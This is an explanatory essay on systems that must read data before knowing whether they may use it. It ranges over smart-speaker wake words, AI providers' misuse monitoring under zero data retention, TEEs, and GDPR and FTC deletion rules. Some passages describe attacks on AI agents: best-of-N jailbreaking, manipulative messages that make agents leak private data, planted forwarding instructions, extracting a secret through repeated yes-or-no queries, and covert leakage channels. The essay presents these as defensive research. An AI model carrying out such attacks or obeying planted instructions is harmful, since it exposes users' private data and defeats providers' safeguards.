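A provider that wants to use the patient's letter for anything besides the booking needs her permission, and its software may have to read the letter to find out whether she has given it. Suppose she has told her assistant to plan her week from her messages but to leave confidential ones alone. The neurology letter is marked "confidential" at the foot of its second page, so the diagnosis is already in the assistant's context by the time it reaches that word. A photo app that is allowed to recognize only people who have agreed has a similar problem, because it has to measure every face in a picture to find out whose it is.

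A consent gate is a rule that a system may keep or use information only if someone has given permission. The gate is easy to apply when something outside the information determines permission, such as a setting on a patient's account. When permission depends on the content, the system has to read the information first. The strongest promise anyone can then make is that, if the system lacks permission, it will end up as if it had never read the information. Garg and colleagues set the same standard for deletion, but here the system may have held the information for only a few seconds.

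### Voice assistants

Smart speakers, the most familiar example, have to process all the sound in a room to detect "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". A small program on the device holds the last few seconds of sound in memory and repeatedly estimates how likely it is that they contain the wake word. If the estimate stays below a threshold, new sound overwrites the old. If it rises above, the speaker starts sending audio to the company's servers, where a larger model may check for the wake word again. Raising the threshold reduces false activations but makes the speaker miss the wake word more often, so companies are unlikely to eliminate false activations.

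In *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Daniel Dubois and colleagues measured false activations by playing 134 hours of television shows twice to popular smart speakers in the United States and Britain. They detected activations by filming the speakers' lights, recording their network traffic and checking the lists of recordings that the companies show to users. They found no sign that the speakers recorded constantly, but the highest rate was 0.95 false activations per hour. On some devices, a tenth of the false activations lasted at least ten seconds, which is long enough to record a sentence or two about a diagnosis.

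Lea Schönherr and colleagues (2020) tested 11 smart speakers for sounds that activate them by accident and published more than 1,000 verified triggers. For example, "a letter" could wake Alexa. Current devices may do better or worse.

Neither experiment shows what the companies did with the audio, but a leak provided some evidence. In 2019 the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained over 1,000 Google Assistant recordings from a contractor who transcribed them, and judged that 153 were conversations in which nobody had said the wake word. The leak shows that accidental recordings reached human listeners. It doesn't show that 15% of all activations were false, since Google may not have chosen the recordings at random.

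Users sued both Apple and Google that year. Apple agreed to pay $95 million in a settlement that became public in January 2025, and Google agreed to pay $68 million a year later. Both denied wrongdoing, and because they settled, no court decided how often the assistants had recorded private conversations. To claim up to $20 per device from Apple, people had to swear from memory that Siri had activated unintentionally during a private conversation. Apple also had to confirm that it had deleted the Siri recordings it collected before October 2019, and the settlement relied on Apple's word for this.

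Still, a verifier can watch the network to see when the gate opens, because the program that reads everything runs in the user's home and normally sends nothing. She can't do this with a service that reads everything on its own servers.

### Looking for misuse across many requests

AI companies check business customers' prompts for misuse, including prompts from customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. Whether the provider may keep a conversation depends on whether the conversation is dangerous. A classifier can check each request and then discard it, but some attacks are visible only across several requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes questions that each look like ordinary research but together suggest that someone is preparing a cyberattack.

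Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request. If each variation has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is about 95% ($1 - 0.99^{300}$). A classifier that keeps no record of earlier requests can only process the 300 prompts separately. Anthropic also wants to detect espionage and extortion campaigns and, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the use of stolen customer credentials.

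Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time without remembering something. It could remember much less than the full text. A count of refused requests would expose a single account that tried 300 variations of a request. But an attacker who spreads them over 100 accounts might be refused only three times on each, and the provider has to compare the text of the requests to connect them. Stored text also lets a person investigate a flagged session. If a monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand of ten million harmless sessions, someone has to sort out 10,000 false alarms.

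This is a good reason to keep something for a while, but not to keep it where the provider's staff can read it. Anthropic at first kept conversations and let some staff read them. Since 9 June 2026 it has required customers of its strongest models, including those with ZDR agreements, to let it keep their conversations for 30 days. Its staff can't read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in certain cases, such as after an automated flag. Anthropic says that each access is recorded in a log that reviewers can't alter. Some customers refused these terms. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models with secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 to avoid exposing the questions.

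OpenAI announced an alternative, Private Safety Processing, in August and offers it to eligible business customers. Consumer ChatGPT plans are excluded, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. It could therefore cover a clinic's assistant but not the patient's own ChatGPT account.

Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's implementation guide, describes how the system stores and checks selected interactions. When a classifier flags an interaction as suspicious or a sampling rule selects one, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete them earlier. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location. If the customer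 also uses its own encryption key, OpenAI's key alone can't open the record. Automated systems look for patterns, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversation with OpenAI to appeal.

In September Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta on 24 November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic that the customer can store in its own cloud account, and flags go to the customer's staff. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, some customers can use the Fable models with ZDR until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is widely available.

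The two companies now offer several arrangements. OpenAI reserves the right to move particular customers from ZDR to a stricter arrangement for some models, with written notice.

| Arrangement | Where the text stays | Who may read it, besides automated systems |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for its strongest models | With Anthropic or the cloud company, for at least 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
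| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI: ZDR with Private Safety Processing | In the customer's storage, for 30 days, if flagged or sampled | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI: Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | With OpenAI, encrypted | Nobody, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI: Safety Retention | With OpenAI, if a classifier flags it | OpenAI's reviewers |

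A clinic that chose OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) version could end up storing an encrypted copy of the patient's letter for a month, even though the patient had heard the words "zero data retention". The phrase would be true of OpenAI's own servers, but a court or a thief might get the copy from the clinic. It would also be true that the letter is used only for the permitted purpose only if that purpose includes safety monitoring, because software reads the letter to decide whether it is part of an attack.

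Storing only a sample also reduces safety. Suppose the classifier finds nothing suspicious in any single question of an attack, and the sampling rule picks 10% of requests at random. The system would store both questions of a two-question attack 1% of the time, and at least two questions of a 20-question attack about 61% of the time. Anthropic's default rule avoids this problem by keeping everything.

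Sending alerts to the customer works well if someone has stolen its password or an employee is misusing the model, but badly if the customer is the attacker, who then learns that the misuse has been detected. OpenAI still sees the alert's category and severity and can cut the customer off, but it would have to do so without reading the conversation. To show that an alert was a mistake, an honest customer might have to hand over the text it wanted to protect.

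A customer can check some of this by inspecting its own storage. Cloud key services also normally log each use of a key, so the customer can see when a stored record was decrypted, but the log doesn't show what the software did with the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, which appeared before OpenAI's technical paper, makes the related point that a company's systems may have access to data that its employees can't see. These arrangements also cover only the stored copy, and the prompt still passes through the provider's servers in readable form when the model answers it.

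The monitor could run in a TEE, with attestation showing the customer which program reads the text. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) argues that misuse prevention and privacy need not conflict if all requests must pass through checks in such hardware, but considers the difficulty of auditing the hardware the biggest obstacle. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, also proposes combining safety checks with attestation, and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems. Updates are difficult because misuse changes quickly, and customers have little time to examine each version of a monitor that the company can replace every day.

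### Inspecting information before buying it

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described a consent gate in the market for information. A buyer doesn't know what information is worth until seeing it, but by then, as Arrow put it, "he has in effect acquired it without cost". This problem, called the disclosure paradox, explains why an inventor hesitates to show an idea to an investor, who may be unwilling to pay for something she hasn't seen. A confidentiality agreement helps only if the inventor can later prove that the investor used the idea, which can be hard, as the Navier–Stokes dispute shows.

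A language model with fixed weights loses access to a document once the document and everything computed from it are deleted, whereas people can't forget on request. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, by Nasim Rahaman and colleagues (2024), uses this property in a simulated market. An agent with a question and a budget reads sellers' passages in full, then decides which are worth the price. The passages it doesn't buy are removed from its memory before it writes the answer. Agents that could inspect passages before buying produced better answers. The researchers also found biases that led models to make irrational purchases.

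The experiment shows that inspection followed by forgetting is useful, but it doesn't show that a suspicious seller could check the forgetting. The researchers ran the whole market themselves, so no buyer had a chance to keep a copy. A real seller, like the patient, would have to rely on someone else's statement that a passage was gone.

Matthew Stephenson and colleagues (2025) add hardware to the idea in *NDAI Agreements*. The inventor's agent and the investor's agent meet inside a TEE, where the inventor's agent reveals the invention and they bargain. If they agree, the program releases the invention and the payment together. Otherwise it deletes everything. The paper models this bargaining mathematically and does not test working agents. It shows that the inventor can safely disclose everything as long as the invention is worth less than a threshold, which depends on how well the TEE deters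 theft. Above the threshold, she does better to disclose part of the invention than nothing. If the agents sometimes make mistakes, limits on what they may pay or accept preserve most of the benefit.

The threshold is a sensible way to think about the physical attacks on TEEs described earlier. Nobody is likely to tamper with a server's memory to read one patient's letter, but an industrial secret worth a billion dollars might justify the effort. But the model assumes that the parties can estimate the cost of an attack, and a newly discovered attack could suddenly lower that cost.

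Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe a more general version called trusted capable model environments. Several parties give private inputs to a model they all trust. The model must keep nothing between tasks, explicit rules govern where information may flow, and its inputs and outputs are restricted. Cryptographers can already let two people find out who is richer without revealing their wealth, but nobody has a practical cryptographic method for judging whether two unpublished proofs rest on the same idea, which a model can do. Buckmaster and Alpöge could in principle have put their drafts into such an environment with OpenAI's proof and received only a verdict on how similar the drafts were to it, but this would not have given them any information about training.

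With this flexibility, the protection no longer follows from mathematics alone. The model may misjudge the proofs, or one party may plant an instruction in its own input that tells the model to repeat the other party's text. The restriction on outputs then matters most, because a model that can answer only "yes" or "no" can't reproduce a proof in one reply, even if instructed to.

### How much the answers reveal

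Deleting everything inside the environment doesn't remove information that has already left it. The investor knows whether the deal went through and, if the agents negotiated, perhaps the price they reached. That may tell her that the invention works.

One yes-or-no reply carries at most 1 bit of information. After $k$ such replies there are at most $2^k$ possible sequences of answers, so

$$\Pr[\text{correct guess after } k \text{ replies}] \le 2^k \times \Pr[\text{correct guess before}].$$

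If the secret is one of 1,048,576 equally likely possibilities, ten yes-or-no answers can raise the chance of guessing it to at most 1 in 1,024. Twenty can identify it with certainty, because $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$. A questioner could therefore find any six-digit code by asking whether it is above 500,000, then halving the remaining range each time. This would work even if the agent erased the code from its memory after every answer, as long as it had the code again for the next question.

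A limit on bits protects long secrets far better than short ones. The patient's whole letter might take thousands of bits to describe, but one reply can reveal whether it mentions epilepsy. The limit also has to count everything the questioner can observe. If the agent can answer yes, answer no or refuse, 20 replies can distinguish about 3.5 billion possibilities ($3^{20}$). Response times can add more. Ordinary prose can carry far more information. If each token can be any of 100,000, a 100-token reply could carry up to about 1,660 bits. The experiments by Fairoze and colleagues showed that a secret can affect text that looks harmless.

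Deliberately adding random errors to an agent's replies reduces how much information they reveal. If the agent gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time, each reply reveals at most about 0.19 bits, and 20 replies reveal under 4 bits. But a buyer may not find a service with that many errors worth using.

The other remedy is to limit the number of questions, but this conflicts with forgetting. An agent that wipes its memory after each reply can't count the questions it has answered, so another program has to. If several people might be working together, that program also has to identify them and perhaps record what they asked. Gogia's point about misuse also applies here. A service can't limit what it reveals over time without keeping some record, and the list of questions about the patient's letter may itself suggest what the letter says.

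### Agents that hold secrets while they work

An assistant that books appointments can't answer only "yes" or "no", and it talks to outsiders who may try to trick it. Models make many mistakes when left to decide what to reveal, as the disclosure tests showed. Several designs therefore don't leave that decision to the model.

AirGapAgent, a system by Eugene Bagdasarian and colleagues (2024), uses two models. Before any exchange with an outsider, the first model reads the user's task and all her data, and selects the details the task requires. The second model talks to the outsider but receives only those details. In the patient's case, it would receive the department and the six-week window. If the clinic's booking system claimed that an emergency required her full medical history, the second model could not disclose it because it would never have received it.

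The researchers tested this kind of trick, in which an outsider invents a situation that seems to justify disclosure. In normal conditions, an ordinary agent running on Google's Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the data it should have withheld. That fell to 45% when the outsider sent a single manipulative message. AirGapAgent protected 97% under the same attack, and the paper reports that it could still do its tasks. The remaining errors come mostly from the first model's selection of what data is necessary. Later results from *CIMemories* suggest that this is difficult for models when necessary and unnecessary details concern the same subject. The second model can also misuse the data it receives.

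Other systems attach labels to data and use ordinary code to enforce them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, CaMeL. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to open the letter, extract the department and the window, and send them to the clinic. A second model, which has no access to tools, extracts these details. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may read it. If the letter contained a planted sentence such as "forward this to the following address", the second model would read it but couldn't add a step to the program.

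The rule for readers is simple. If the program computes a value from $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, and $R(x)$ is the set of people allowed to read $x$, then

$$R(\text{result}) = R(x_1) \cap \cdots \cap R(x_n).$$

Suppose only the patient and the clinic may read the letter, while the patient, the clinic and her insurer may read her address. Anything computed from both carries the label "patient and clinic", and the interpreter stops the program if it tries to send the result to the insurer. This check doesn't depend on the wording, so it works the same way whether the text says "epilepsy" or only hints at it.

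AgentDojo is a set of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent without them, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Some tasks fail because the first model has to write the program without seeing the data, so it can't easily handle a request such as "do whatever the letter says".

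FIDES, which Manuel Costa and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the planning model choose its steps as it goes. But once the letter enters the model's context, everything the model writes afterwards might depend on it, so all of it must carry the letter's label. After a few documents, the agent may be unable to send anything to anyone. FIDES limits this by storing documents in variables that the planner can pass to a tool without reading them. If the planner needs to know something about a document, it can ask a separate model for an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. The paper reports that FIDES's policies stopped the attacks in AgentDojo and that the agent completed more tasks when data was hidden in variables than with labels alone.

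With these systems, a verifier can examine the rules and the code that enforces them, which is better than relying on the model's usual behaviour. Attestation could show her that this code is running. For the insurance quotes, she could check that no value labelled as coming from the letter enters the ranking step, which would establish non-use without hundreds of paired sessions. But the guarantee is only as good as the labels. Somebody has to decide that the clinic may receive the department's name from the letter but not most of its other contents. If the software asks the patient to approve every such exception, the patient may start approving them without reading.

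Small leaks also remain. Debenedetti and colleagues note that a program can reveal a private number by fetching a web page that number of times, or reveal one bit by stopping with an error. Like noninterference, rules about where the letter may go don't rule out the system keeping what it read.

### What the law asks a provider to show

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consulting personal data counts as processing it. A system therefore needs a legal basis to read the letter, even if only to find out whether it may use it. That basis can be consent or another ground, such as performing a contract, but health data like the diagnosis require an additional justification, such as explicit consent. A provider can't defend an unlawful reading by showing that it deleted everything a second later, although the deletion would presumably reduce the harm.

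If the provider relies on consent, the regulation requires it to be able to show that the patient consented. Consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful. When the patient has a right to erasure, the provider must delete her data without undue delay and normally has a month to tell her what it has done. It must also tell anyone it passed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. These duties are much weaker than the deletion standard of Garg and colleagues.

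The regulation's accountability principle makes the provider responsible for demonstrating that it complied, which helps the patient, who would otherwise have to prove misuse herself. But the regulation doesn't specify what proves deletion. A provider would usually offer policies, logs and audit reports, all of which a deceptive one could falsify.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, set out a test for information in a model's weights in its Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant": that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data through queries, even unintentionally. The assessment must cover all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Regulators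 have to decide case by case, and can consider how the developer selected the data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted membership inference, extraction and similar attacks.

The Board gives no number for "insignificant", so it is unclear whether, for example, a 0.2% chance of reproducing a passage that appeared once in training would pass. A chatbot that refuses to recite private text could pass the part of the test about queries and still fail the part about extraction, because the provider has the weights and can measure what the model would produce without the refusals. Given the evidence on failed extraction, a provider also shouldn't rely on a few unsuccessful attacks to show that its model is anonymous. If the provider's documents don't convince the regulator, the regulator may conclude that the provider has failed in its duty of accountability.

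The Opinion also covers models built on unlawfully processed data. A regulator can fine the provider or order it to erase that data and, in some cases, the whole dataset or the model.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models. One of the first was Everalbum, which made the photo app Ever. According to the FTC, the app had switched on face recognition for many users without asking, and the company had kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In 2021 the FTC ordered Everalbum to delete those photos, along with any models and algorithms it had developed wholly or partly with users' photos or face data obtained in this way. The company had to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury. The FTC made similar orders against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 over children's data and against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in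 2023 over face recognition.

Deleting the whole model avoids the question of whether unlearning worked, because no weights remain that could hold the data. But a sworn statement of deletion is evidence only of what a company believes and is willing to risk. It gives a careless company a strong reason to search thoroughly, but the search can still miss copies. In a 2023 case, the US government alleged that when parents asked Amazon to delete their children's Alexa recordings, the company failed to delete the written transcripts from all its databases. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, without admitting wrongdoing.

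An order against models developed "in whole or in part" with improper data could also cover later models that learned from the outputs of a deleted model. To enforce the order against them, the FTC would need records of what each later model was trained on.
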